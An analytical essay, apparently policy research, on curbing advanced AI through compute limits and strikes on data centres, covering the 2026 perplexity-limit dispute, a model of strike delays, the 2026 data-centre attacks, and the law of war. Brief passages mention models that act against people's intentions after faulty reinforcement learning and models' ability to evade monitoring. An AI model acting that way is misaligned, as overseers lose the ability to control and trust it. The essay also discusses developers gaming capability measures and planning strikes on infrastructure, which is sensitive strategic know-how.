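Abecassis would prefer a much earlier threshold, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Governments can monitor both, and a rival would have years to respond. He accepts that this would delay other benefits of advanced AI. It would also be hard to introduce now, because the United States already has huge concentrations of compute. A limit at that level would require it to switch off data centres, a much bigger demand than not building something new.

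The later thresholds also fall into Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for arms control. The same chips may train a chatbot or a military superintelligence, and no simple measurement separates the two the way enrichment levels separate fuel from weapons material. The AI inspector that Hendrycks suggests might help, but both countries would have to trust it and know that the code it had checked was the code actually running.

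Slowing AI down at any of these thresholds would also prolong the uncertainty that Sarah Kreps fears. If each year of uncertainty carried a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken attack, the total risk would be about 4 per cent over two years and 18 per cent over ten. But faster progress would make each year more frightening for states. If it raised the annual risk to 10 per cent, two years of fast progress would be about as dangerous as ten years of slow progress. Her argument for speed therefore works only if development is also open enough for states to see what their rivals are doing and stay calm.

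### The perplexity dispute

In late 2026, American AI companies began arguing about a threshold of their own. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to "common limits" on their models. Developers would pass each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, expanded on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI wants shared rules so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage. By its own account, the pause it imposed on its strongest models that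 September came "at a real competitive cost".

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a figure calculated from a model's pretraining loss. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

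A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. That loss falls within the range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities.

According to Constantin, OpenAI did not say in the proposal where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

The number is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 105. If one company divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 210, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, and the second company appears to have gone far past the limit. Dividing by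 the number of letters instead would fix this. But OpenAI calculated its scores on its own private code, and a test that every company could see might end up in their training data.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes three more objections in Kaplan's reply. The most damaging is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

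Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share this worry in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that it would score badly on ordinary text.

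Kaplan's last objection is that limits on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

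Nobody in this dispute rejects limits. Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, and Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be useful, though less so than other ways to slow development. But the companies involved still disagree on what to measure, even though they are American and have full access to their own models, and two hostile governments would find it harder to agree.

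One advantage of perplexity is that an inspector could measure it on a secret text without learning much about how the developer had built the model, much as a nuclear inspector can test dust from a pipe without learning much about the centrifuges. The developer might show the inspector a weaker model and hide the best one, though, and spies would find it difficult to measure perplexity from outside. It could be part of an agreement that already included inspections, but a state without inspectors could not use it to decide when to attack.

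Better evidence on detection would not be hard to collect. Independent analysts could publish estimates of how good each company's internal models were, and companies could later reveal how good they had actually been. Inspectors could visit a cooperative data centre and try to work out what its chips were doing while the operators tried to fool them. Arnold's objection would be much weaker if analysts were usually right to within a month or two and inspectors usually saw through the deception. It would be much stronger if AI companies found that automated research produced years of progress within weeks.

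### A model of strikes on compute

A rival that saw superintelligence coming would still need an attack that worked. A 2026 computer model estimates how far destroying compute would set back the United States or China.

The model tracks effective compute, which is the number of calculations a country can do multiplied by how efficiently its methods use them. If a new method halves the calculations needed to train a given AI system, the country's effective compute doubles without any new chips. The model sets a threshold of effective compute for superintelligence and compares when a country would reach it with and without an attack.

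It takes its forecast of the world's chips from earlier work and estimates how each country's share is spread across data centres. China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14 per cent and falls to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, because the model assumes that the United States has partly cut off China's chip imports. A separate model from the AI Futures Project estimates how quickly software improves with a given amount of compute.

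The attacks come in three sizes:

- A minimal attack destroys either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain.
- A medium attack destroys both.
- A maximal attack destroys 90 per cent of the country's compute and then 90 per cent of what it adds every month.

Destroying data centres alone delays superintelligence only slightly, even if a country loses 90 per cent of its compute, because so many new chips keep arriving. The maximum delay from attacking the supply chain is nearly ten times as long, but such an attack works best years in advance, because by the time models are obviously dangerous the country has already installed most of the chips it needs. Combining the two adds little to the maximum delay but remains effective for longer. The maximal attack works much better than either, though the attacker has to keep bombing.

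To see why supply matters so much, suppose a country has 100 units of compute and would normally double its total every year.

| Attack | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| The country loses 90% of its compute | 110 (10 months behind) | 310 (4 months behind) | 710 (2 months behind) |
| It loses 90% of its new supply | 110 (10 months behind) | 130 (19 months behind) | 170 (27 months behind) |
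| It loses 90% of both | 20 (40 months behind) | 40 (40 months behind) | 80 (40 months behind) |

Better software shortens these delays. If it also made each chip twice as effective every year, the country in the last row would be 20 months behind instead of 40.

In the full model, no attack during the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. The suggested rule of thumb is that a strike would cause a delay of one to five years, depending on the timing and size of the attack. Even that delay would require destroying several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country. The task would be harder for China than for the United States, because American compute is spread across more sites and China's armed forces have less reach. China would also damage a supply chain that it relies on for its own chips.

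The estimate of several dozen targets may be too low. Epoch AI tracks 86 sites, and even if all of them were American, they would contain only about three-fifths of the country's compute. On present figures, an attacker would struggle to destroy 90 per cent of American compute with a few dozen strikes, though the largest data centres may come to hold a greater share.

### How the defender could recover

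In the model, the government of the country under attack can also give nine-tenths of the country's surviving compute to the leading AI company, which then uses all of it for research. This almost cancels the effect of a medium attack.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading company has 25. If the company uses 37 per cent of its share to serve customers, as the model assumes, it has about 16 units left for research. An attack then destroys 80 of the country's units, and the government gives the company 18 of the remaining 20. The company now has more compute for research than before the attack, but the rest of the country has lost almost all of its AI services. A small attack could therefore speed up the project it was meant to stop, if it frightened the government into taking control.

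All of this assumes that the defender would keep racing almost regardless of its losses, but it might not. After the attacks of September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, and some building projects stalled until Congress agreed in 2002 to share the losses. Investors might be just as reluctant to replace a data centre that a foreign power had bombed. The government could pay instead, but it might prefer to negotiate. A modest attack would then achieve far more than the model predicts.

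The model also assumes that software keeps improving quickly, with AI doing more and more of the research. If progress depends more on large experiments than the model assumes, losing compute would slow it more. The model also counts only the loss of compute and leaves out the harm a war would do to the rest of the economy, which could slow AI just as much.

War games offer limited support for the model's result. Abecassis writes that the American and Chinese teams in exercises he has seen often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed the projects, but he had not yet seen it stop them. He admits that the sample is small, and the games' designers have to decide how well sabotage works.

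### Why a data centre is not a reactor

Israel could set back the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria by destroying one building in each country, because both had bought a reactor from abroad that they could not easily replace. But chip factories make millions of AI chips a year, and a company that loses some can order more, move its work to another site or rent computing from a competitor.

Knowledge survives a strike on a nuclear reactor or a data centre. Iraq still had its scientists after the raid on Osiraq, and Saddam gave them far more money. But they had to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, and knowing how to do that did not make the work much quicker. An AI researcher who remembers a better training method can use it on whatever chips remain, and will need fewer of them to get the same result.

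A trained model is also a file, so an engineer can copy it, unlike a kilogram of plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits on a drive the size of a paperback. If somebody had saved a copy elsewhere, an attack on the data centre a day after training finished would leave its most valuable product, the model, intact.

But that copy would be of little use without chips to run it. An intelligence explosion would need enough compute to run huge numbers of AI researchers at once. Destroying most of a country's compute would slow its project even if every model survived, which is the best argument that a late attack could still achieve something.

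A state also has less need to bomb its rival's data centre if it can steal the rival's best model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that the theft might keep it competitive.

Developers may also become less dependent on large sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM would have trouble stopping advances that do not need big clusters in known places. Spreading one training run across several distant sites is slower and harder than using one, but a developer that expected an attack might do it anyway. The same paper warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks.

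### Striking early or striking late

An early strike on the supply chain would cause the longest delay and require the fewest targets, but nobody would yet know whether the project was dangerous, or even whether superintelligence was possible. Raids on nuclear programmes had the same problem. It is worse with AI because a state that waited for clear evidence would face a rival with more chips, better methods and perhaps finished models that it could copy.

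An attack would also make the next decision harder, because the country attacked would probably scatter and hide its remaining projects and put them under military control, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme after 1981. The attacker might gain two years but be unable to see what its rival was doing for most of that time. If it had wanted the time to make AI safer, a rival working in secret and looking for weapons to prevent another attack would undermine that aim.

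Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, tries to avoid these problems by making data centres easy to destroy. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country could quickly destroy its rival's if the rival broke the agreement. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the other.

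Forethought doubts this would work. A country planning to cheat could keep backing up its models and methods somewhere safe, and would still have them after losing its data centres. A rival would also have to destroy the country's chip factories, and eventually the robots that could build new ones, which could amount to most of the physical economy.

The country enforcing the agreement would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace under mutual assured destruction by discouraging an attack, but under Plan A it would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. Forethought considers automating the bombing with AI systems as a possible fix, but a false alarm would then destroy much of the world's computing before anyone could check it.

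The most useful measurement for predicting the effect of a strike would be how much AI research slows when researchers lose most of their compute. A company could test this by giving some of its teams a tenth of their usual share. China is already a rough experiment of this kind. It has far less compute than the United States, yet Hendrycks and Khoja report Wildeford and Delaney's view that the two countries were probably only months apart in AI in 2025. This suggests that losing compute slows progress less than one might expect. However, Chinese companies can learn from American research and models, and a country could not do this if its rivals all kept their work secret. The attacks of 2026 also provided some direct evidence on how quickly damaged data centres can return to service.

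## Data centres as military assets: the attacks of 2026 and the law

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. An Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged soon afterwards. Russia had fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centres in 2022, but The Intercept (2026) describes the Amazon strikes as the first deliberate attack on privately owned data centres. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), a post by the British charity CEOBS, cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October.

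### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that the drones caused fires and power cuts at the sites in the Emirates, and that fighting the fires did further damage. In Bahrain a drone apparently landed near the data centre, and it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the building. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), a post on an international law blog, reports that Amazon advised customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions.

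Amazon's customers recovered much faster than its damaged data centres. Eleven days after the attack, the sites in the Emirates were still not working normally. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. By then most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

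Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the sites to identify their role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Nobody has shown publicly that the sites had such a role. Amazon sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, and American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, which runs largely on Amazon's computers, during the war. But Just Security notes that American rules normally keep military data inside the United States or on military premises. If armed forces used the Gulf sites at all, they were more likely running AI there than storing files, because a nearby computer responds faster.

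On 11 March a strike hit a bank's data centre in Tehran, which the United States and Israel were bombing at the time. By then, data centres had been attacked on both sides of the Gulf. Iran has since threatened further attacks. The Intercept describes an Iranian list of "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", and in October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables serving them would be targets if fighting resumed.

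### Russia and Ukraine

Russian forces began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres in mid-September. By 8 October they had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. The Russian defence ministry called the campaign a "forced digital detox". Ukraine then struck three Yandex data centres in four days. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, along with maps, taxi, email and cloud computing services.

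| Date in 2026 | Target | Damage | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Datagroup, Kyiv | Site damaged, services ran from backups | The company described the effects |
| 26 September | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Site shut down, several television channels interrupted | Press reports |
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown | Yandex confirmed the shutdown |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled | Yandex confirmed it, and a Ukrainian drone maker claimed the strike |
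| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Site completely offline | Yandex confirmed it |
| Week of 12 October | Sberbank site under construction | Extent unclear | Press reports |
| Announced 7 December | Ukrtelecom, Kharkiv | Extent unclear | Russian defence ministry's claim |

The details of the Kyiv strikes come from Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). Yandex could not say when its equipment in Kaluga would work again, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports that the drone maker, Fire Point, said the Kaluga site was Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, about a twentieth of Colossus 2's capacity.

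*Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation for Russia's attacks on similar targets. President Zelensky said "we always respond in mirror-like fashion", without claiming the strikes, according to *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026). The intended target of the first strike is not entirely certain, because the Sasovo data centre occupies part of a machine-tool plant, and *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (The Insider, 2026) says the drones struck the plant. But two more Yandex sites were hit in the next three days, so Ukraine was probably targeting the computers.

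After the first strike, Yandex moved work to its four other data centres, but its network connectivity still fell to about 70 per cent of normal, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. Each further loss was harder to absorb. If a company has five equal data centres, each 70 per cent full, and loses one, the other four can take on its work by running at 88 per cent. If it loses another, the remaining three would have to run at 117 per cent, so some services would stop. An attacker therefore gains more by hitting several sites within a few days than by hitting them months apart.

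The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026) reported in November that nearly 90 per cent of Russia's cloud capacity was in use. At that level, the company in the example could not absorb the loss of even one site.

Someone also tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius on 18 October. Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the arsonists were more likely targeting equipment for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. MAIM's supporters expect this kind of deniable sabotage early in a crisis, and it left the victim unsure who did it or why.

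### Did anyone attack to slow down AI?

None of the attackers said it wanted to slow the development of advanced AI. Iran talked about military and intelligence support, Ukraine about retaliation, and Russia about a digital detox and later about military communications. Most of the sites handled ordinary business such as payments, websites and broadcasting.

The Yandex strikes came closest to an attack on AI. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company used to train its YandexGPT language models. When Meduza reported on the fire, nobody outside Yandex knew whether the machines had survived. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have trouble replacing. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) says the strikes had derailed Russian AI research. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions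 Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) makes the weaker claim that they added to existing shortages of chips and electricity.

Even a total loss would barely have affected the global AI race. When Yandex announced the three supercomputers in 2021, they had fewer than 4,000 A100s between them, equal to roughly 1,200 H100s. Colossus 2 has more than a thousand times as much compute. A university close to the Kremlin estimates that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

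Iran came closer to threatening a frontier project when it named Stargate UAE, a campus in the Emirates planned at ten square miles, as a possible target. Its motive was again the war with the United States and Israel, and the threat doesn't show that Iran feared what the computers would produce. The attacks of 2026 are therefore good evidence that states will bomb data centres during a war, but not that they would start one to stop an AI project.

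### How Russia responded

Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons and Ukraine has none, yet Ukraine disabled important computing sites deep inside Russia. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons and kept attacking Ukraine by conventional means, as it had for years. Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026) reports that on 7 December the Russian defence ministry announced another strike on a data centre, this one in Kharkiv. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian data centres before October, so it is hard to identify anything it did specifically in response to the attacks on Yandex.

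Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to the country's sovereignty or territorial integrity. Losing email, taxis and payments for a few days falls far short of that threshold. The case still weakens the claim that any attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would bring nuclear retaliation, and it shows that a nuclear arsenal may fail to deter such an attack.

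We can learn much less about China and the United States from Ukraine's attack on a Russian data centre. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, and Ukraine had already hit Russian refineries and bombers, so attacking a data centre was a small escalation. Attacking an American data centre in peacetime would be a far larger one. American leaders might also think they were losing the basis of their future security, whereas the computers Russia lost would never have changed the balance of power.

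Whether the attacker has nuclear weapons also affects the response. Russia could retaliate heavily without fearing a Ukrainian nuclear strike. If China attacked an American data centre, American leaders would be under pressure to respond violently because of the size of the loss, but also to limit their response because China has nuclear weapons. A closer parallel is the conflict of May 2025, when India and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at each other's air bases for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire. Nuclear-armed states can therefore exchange limited strikes without using nuclear weapons, but neither India nor Pakistan was trying to stop a project that it expected to leave it defenceless.

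### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The law of armed conflict applies once fighting has begun, whoever started it. It forbids attacks on civilian objects and allows attacks on military objectives, with no category in between. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States have not, but the same test binds them as customary law.

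An attacker has to apply the test to each object separately. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that a state cannot treat an enemy's whole energy sector or transport network as a target just because parts of it serve the army. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not, on its own, make an Amazon building in Bahrain a military objective. *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, published by West Point's Lieber Institute, raises the same issue about 21 Ukrainian strikes on warehouses of the Russian retailer Wildberries. By that reasoning, proof that one Yandex site served the Russian army would not have justified attacking the other two.

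A data centre is a military objective while it processes military intelligence or runs software for choosing targets. It becomes civilian again when that work ends, unless the enemy plans to resume it. Just Security adds that having trained a military AI model in the past does not make a data centre a military objective. Once the finished model runs elsewhere, destroying the data centre that trained it would no longer disrupt the enemy's operations.

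Lawyers disagree about how to establish an object's future use, which the protocol calls "purpose". Schmitt wants evidence strong enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put the object to military use. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at West Point, accept weaker evidence. They think a contract providing for military use can be enough to show intent, and that exceptionally powerful computers may qualify because they could run battlefield simulations.

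Almost any frontier AI data centre could run such simulations, so a loose reading of Alcala and Nasu's approach would make most of them targets on the first day of a war. Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that a data centre is a target, and they require that an attack offer a definite military advantage, which it may not if the enemy has plenty of other computers. But Schmitt's standard does more to stop an attacker from treating computing power alone as proof of military use.

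An attacker who is unsure whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. Iran's stated aim was to find out what the Amazon sites were doing, but an attacker has to establish that before striking. Just Security does not give a final verdict on the strikes, because the public does not know what the sites did or what Iran knew about them. If the sites had no military use and were not about to have one, the strikes were unlawful.

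Retaliation is not a lawful reason either. The protocol bars Russia and Ukraine from attacking civilian objects in reprisal, even for the other side's crimes, so Ukraine would have to show that each Yandex site was a military objective. The Russian defence ministry claimed that the Kharkiv data centre provided communications to Ukrainian forces, which is the kind of reason the law accepts. If the claim is true, the data centre was probably a military objective.

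*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both countries' justifications. Russian media have used the article against Ukraine. On a pro-Russian news site, Коледа (2026, *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России*) reports that Milanovic and Schmitt think Ukraine's strikes may be unlawful because Ukraine has not shown that the data centres had a military use. Despite the source's bias, the point follows from the ordinary rules, and it applies equally to the Ukrainian data centres that Russia bombed as a "digital detox".

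A data centre's profits are a more disputed legal ground for attacking it. The United States argues that a state may attack objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it. Schmitt and most governments reject this, because almost every business helps to fund a country at war. An enemy could also use this interpretation against the United States, by applying it to the AI companies that now contribute so much to American wealth.

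### The building, the servers and the data

A large data centre may consist of many buildings, and one building may hold thousands of customers' servers. Schmitt would judge each structure separately. If the army uses one of ten buildings, an attacker may target only that one and must count damage to the other nine as civilian harm.

If the army uses 5 per cent of the servers inside the tenth building, the whole building becomes a military objective under the majority view. Schmitt holds a minority view that the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part. A drone carrying a large explosive charge usually can't hit only that part, because the fire spreads.

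The disagreement extends to how an attacker should weigh harm to civilians. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the other 95 per cent of the servers, because those servers belong to a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count it. The same strike could therefore be lawful under the American approach but excessive under the Red Cross's.

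Alcala and Nasu divide a data centre into three parts: the building with its power and cooling, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. The building has no military character unless it stands somewhere like a military base. The building usually becomes a target because of what the servers and software inside it do.

Governments also disagree about whether data counts as an object, and UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, sets out their restrictive and expansive positions. Suppose that during a war a hacker erases a company's AI model without damaging any machine. Under the expansive position, data is an object, so the hacker has destroyed a civilian object if the model is civilian. Under the restrictive position, data is not an object, so erasing the AI company's most valuable asset may break no targeting rule unless it leads to physical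 harm.

### Weighing harm to civilians

Even when a data centre is a military objective, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. The attacker has to include foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its records. Inconvenience does not count, and Just Security says that even being locked out of a bank account would count only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

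This rule fits data centres badly. Most of the harm from the attacks of 2026 came from services that stopped working, and much of that harm falls outside the calculation. An attacker can't easily predict the harm that does count, because operators rarely reveal which services run in which data centre. Smoke and pollution count because they are physical, but CEOBS finds that people know little about what a burning data centre releases, although many data centres are close to homes.

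Backups reduce both the civilian harm and the military advantage from destroying a server. Alcala and Nasu think that destroying one copy of a file may bring too little advantage for the server to count as a military objective. In Just Security's analysis, the advantage is still definite but small, which makes civilian harm harder to justify. Under either view, armed forces and companies have a legal as well as a practical reason to keep copies elsewhere.

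The attacker must also take feasible precautions. It should check what the target does, choose a time when few people are inside, and use a less destructive method if one would work as well. For a data centre, that could mean a cyberattack on particular servers instead of a missile.

The defender also has duties. Just Security suggests that armed forces avoid sharing data centres with civilians, as South Korea does with a dedicated military centre, or at least keep their work separate from hospital and bank data. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about where to build data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians in a war. Separating military and civilian AI is difficult because companies sell the same models to both kinds of user and may run them on the same chips. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns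 that this sharing could make infrastructure that civilians depend on a target.

The protocol specially protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, because destroying one could release forces that kill many people. Data centres have no such protection. States could agree to add it, but they would first have to decide whether it covered a data centre running a military AI system.

### Starting a war over a training run

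A different body of law governs whether a state may use force in the first place. The United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments and lawyers disagree about how long a state must wait before defending itself.

The classic statement of when a state may strike first in self-defence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the border and destroyed it in December 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments still accept a version of this test, under which a state may act against an imminent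 attack but not a distant danger.

Some lawyers define "imminent" more flexibly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber operations that Schmitt edited, holds that a state may act at its last chance to defend itself effectively, provided the enemy has clearly committed itself to attacking. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the American government went further and claimed a right to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain.

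| When force is lawful | What the state would have to show | Would this cover bombing a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| After an attack begins | The rival has begun an armed attack | No |
| When an attack is imminent | An attack is about to happen and nothing else will stop it | Very unlikely |
| At the last chance to defend | The rival has decided to attack and later defence would fail | Only with strong evidence of a plan to attack |
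| To prevent a future danger | The rival may become able to attack | Perhaps, but few governments accept this standard |

It is hard to justify striking a training run as self-defence because the run is several steps away from an attack. The developer would have to finish the model and find that it works, someone would have to turn it into a weapon, and a government would have to decide to use it. The same run might instead produce a model for medical research or programming. A state that fears the result also has time to negotiate, which makes it hard to argue that force is necessary.

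The trailing state's best legal argument is the last-chance standard. Its leaders could say that they can still destroy the rival's project this month but will be helpless once it succeeds. But the standard also requires the rival to have committed itself to an attack, and having a powerful model does not prove that. The argument would be much stronger if spies obtained the rival's order to disable the trailing state's nuclear forces as soon as training finished. Without such evidence, striking the project would be preventive. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor, and an AI project would usually be further from a weapon than that reactor was.

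Fear that AI will escape human control is an even weaker ground for self-defence, because an accident is not an armed attack. Under international law, a state facing a grave and imminent peril can plead necessity, but the plea cannot excuse aggression. The Security Council could authorise force against a dangerous AI project as a threat to peace. It could not do so against the United States or China, the two countries most likely to build one, because each can veto the decision.

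Threats face the same legal problem. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A public doctrine of bombing rivals' AI projects would therefore be hard to defend legally, even if nobody carried it out.

The law on covert sabotage is less clear. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. Malware that spoils a training run without damaging equipment would probably not qualify, so most lawyers would say the victim could not lawfully bomb the saboteur. The United States, contrary to the court, claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force, but such sabotage might not count as a use of force at all.

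Attacking a data centre in a third country can also bring that country into the war. Iran's strikes put it in an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain as well as with the United States and Israel, as Just Security explains. Similarly, if China bombed an American company's computers in Malaysia, it would be attacking Malaysia too. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) considers the wider effects on international security.

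No court could stop a great power that believed its survival was at stake. But an unlawful attack would give the victim a right to respond with force and help it win allies, so the law gives even a government that doesn't care about it some reason not to attack.

### Protecting data centres

Data centres are hard to defend because they are large and cannot move. Meduza compares them to the warehouses that Ukrainian drones had already been hitting. Generators, spare network links and fire suppression help with accidents and power cuts but do little against explosives.

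Spreading data across several sites is the cheapest way to protect it, though AI training is harder to spread out. Days before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let the government move its data to servers abroad. Wildberries responded to the strikes on its warehouses by spreading its stock across smaller ones, and Meduza suggests that Yandex may do something similar. Russian companies are already looking for capacity in other countries.

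A few companies use Cold War bunkers in Sweden, Britain and Switzerland. The bunkers can protect ordinary servers but are far too small for the largest AI sites.

Supply is a bigger problem than cost in defending AI data centres from air attack. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a long-range attack drone perhaps $50,000, so using one against the other is normally poor value. But if 100 drones attacked a data centre worth $40 billion, stopping them all with one Patriot each would cost $400 million, or 1 per cent of its value. The manufacturer, however, delivered only about 600 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025. At that rate, it would take 14 years to supply 100 to each of the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Guns and small interceptor drones are much cheaper, but they would not stop a ballistic missile.

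War on the Rocks argues that data centres are inadequately defended and need hardening. It also describes a cyberattack in April 2024, which concrete and air defences would not have prevented. Ukrainian hackers reportedly destroyed 300 terabytes of data at a Russian data centre whose customers included oil companies and the military.

Insurers have raised the price of cover in the Gulf. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners must buy separate cover or accept the risk. Amazon can promise to replace its equipment, but the Council on Foreign Relations points out that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle cannot reasonably promise customers that Iran will not attack again. The Emirates are reportedly reviewing the plans for Stargate UAE. In Euronews' *Why are data centres becoming military targets?* (2026), a UN adviser says that Europe should slow down its own large AI sites.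 Modern War Institute finds that investors are still putting money into Saudi Arabia and Oman, attracted by cheap energy, and that Google is building an 840-megawatt campus in Norway.

The Modern War Institute thinks that countries as large as the United States and China gain some protection from keeping data centres inside their borders. Distance helps, since all the sites in the table were within a few hundred kilometres of the attacker's territory. To hit data centres in the United States, China would have to send missiles across the Pacific or smuggle in drones, as Ukraine did for its raid on Russia's bombers.

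Governments also have to decide how close to cities data centres can be built. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise building them far away. The law supports this advice for sites that serve the armed forces, because under the protocol states must avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas where they can.

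## Would a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI attack the leader?

A nuclear-armed state that bombed American data centres to stop an AI project would be starting a war with a country that could destroy it. Its leaders would have to believe that doing nothing was more dangerous. Russia and Ukraine, by contrast, were already at war when they bombed each other's data centres.

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine what could lead a government to believe this. They set aside the technical questions, assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues, and ask how governments would react.

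### When a preventive attack is most likely

In their framework, the pressure on a state to attack depends on how it expects power to shift, how well an attack would work, how much it would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their judgements at some length in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

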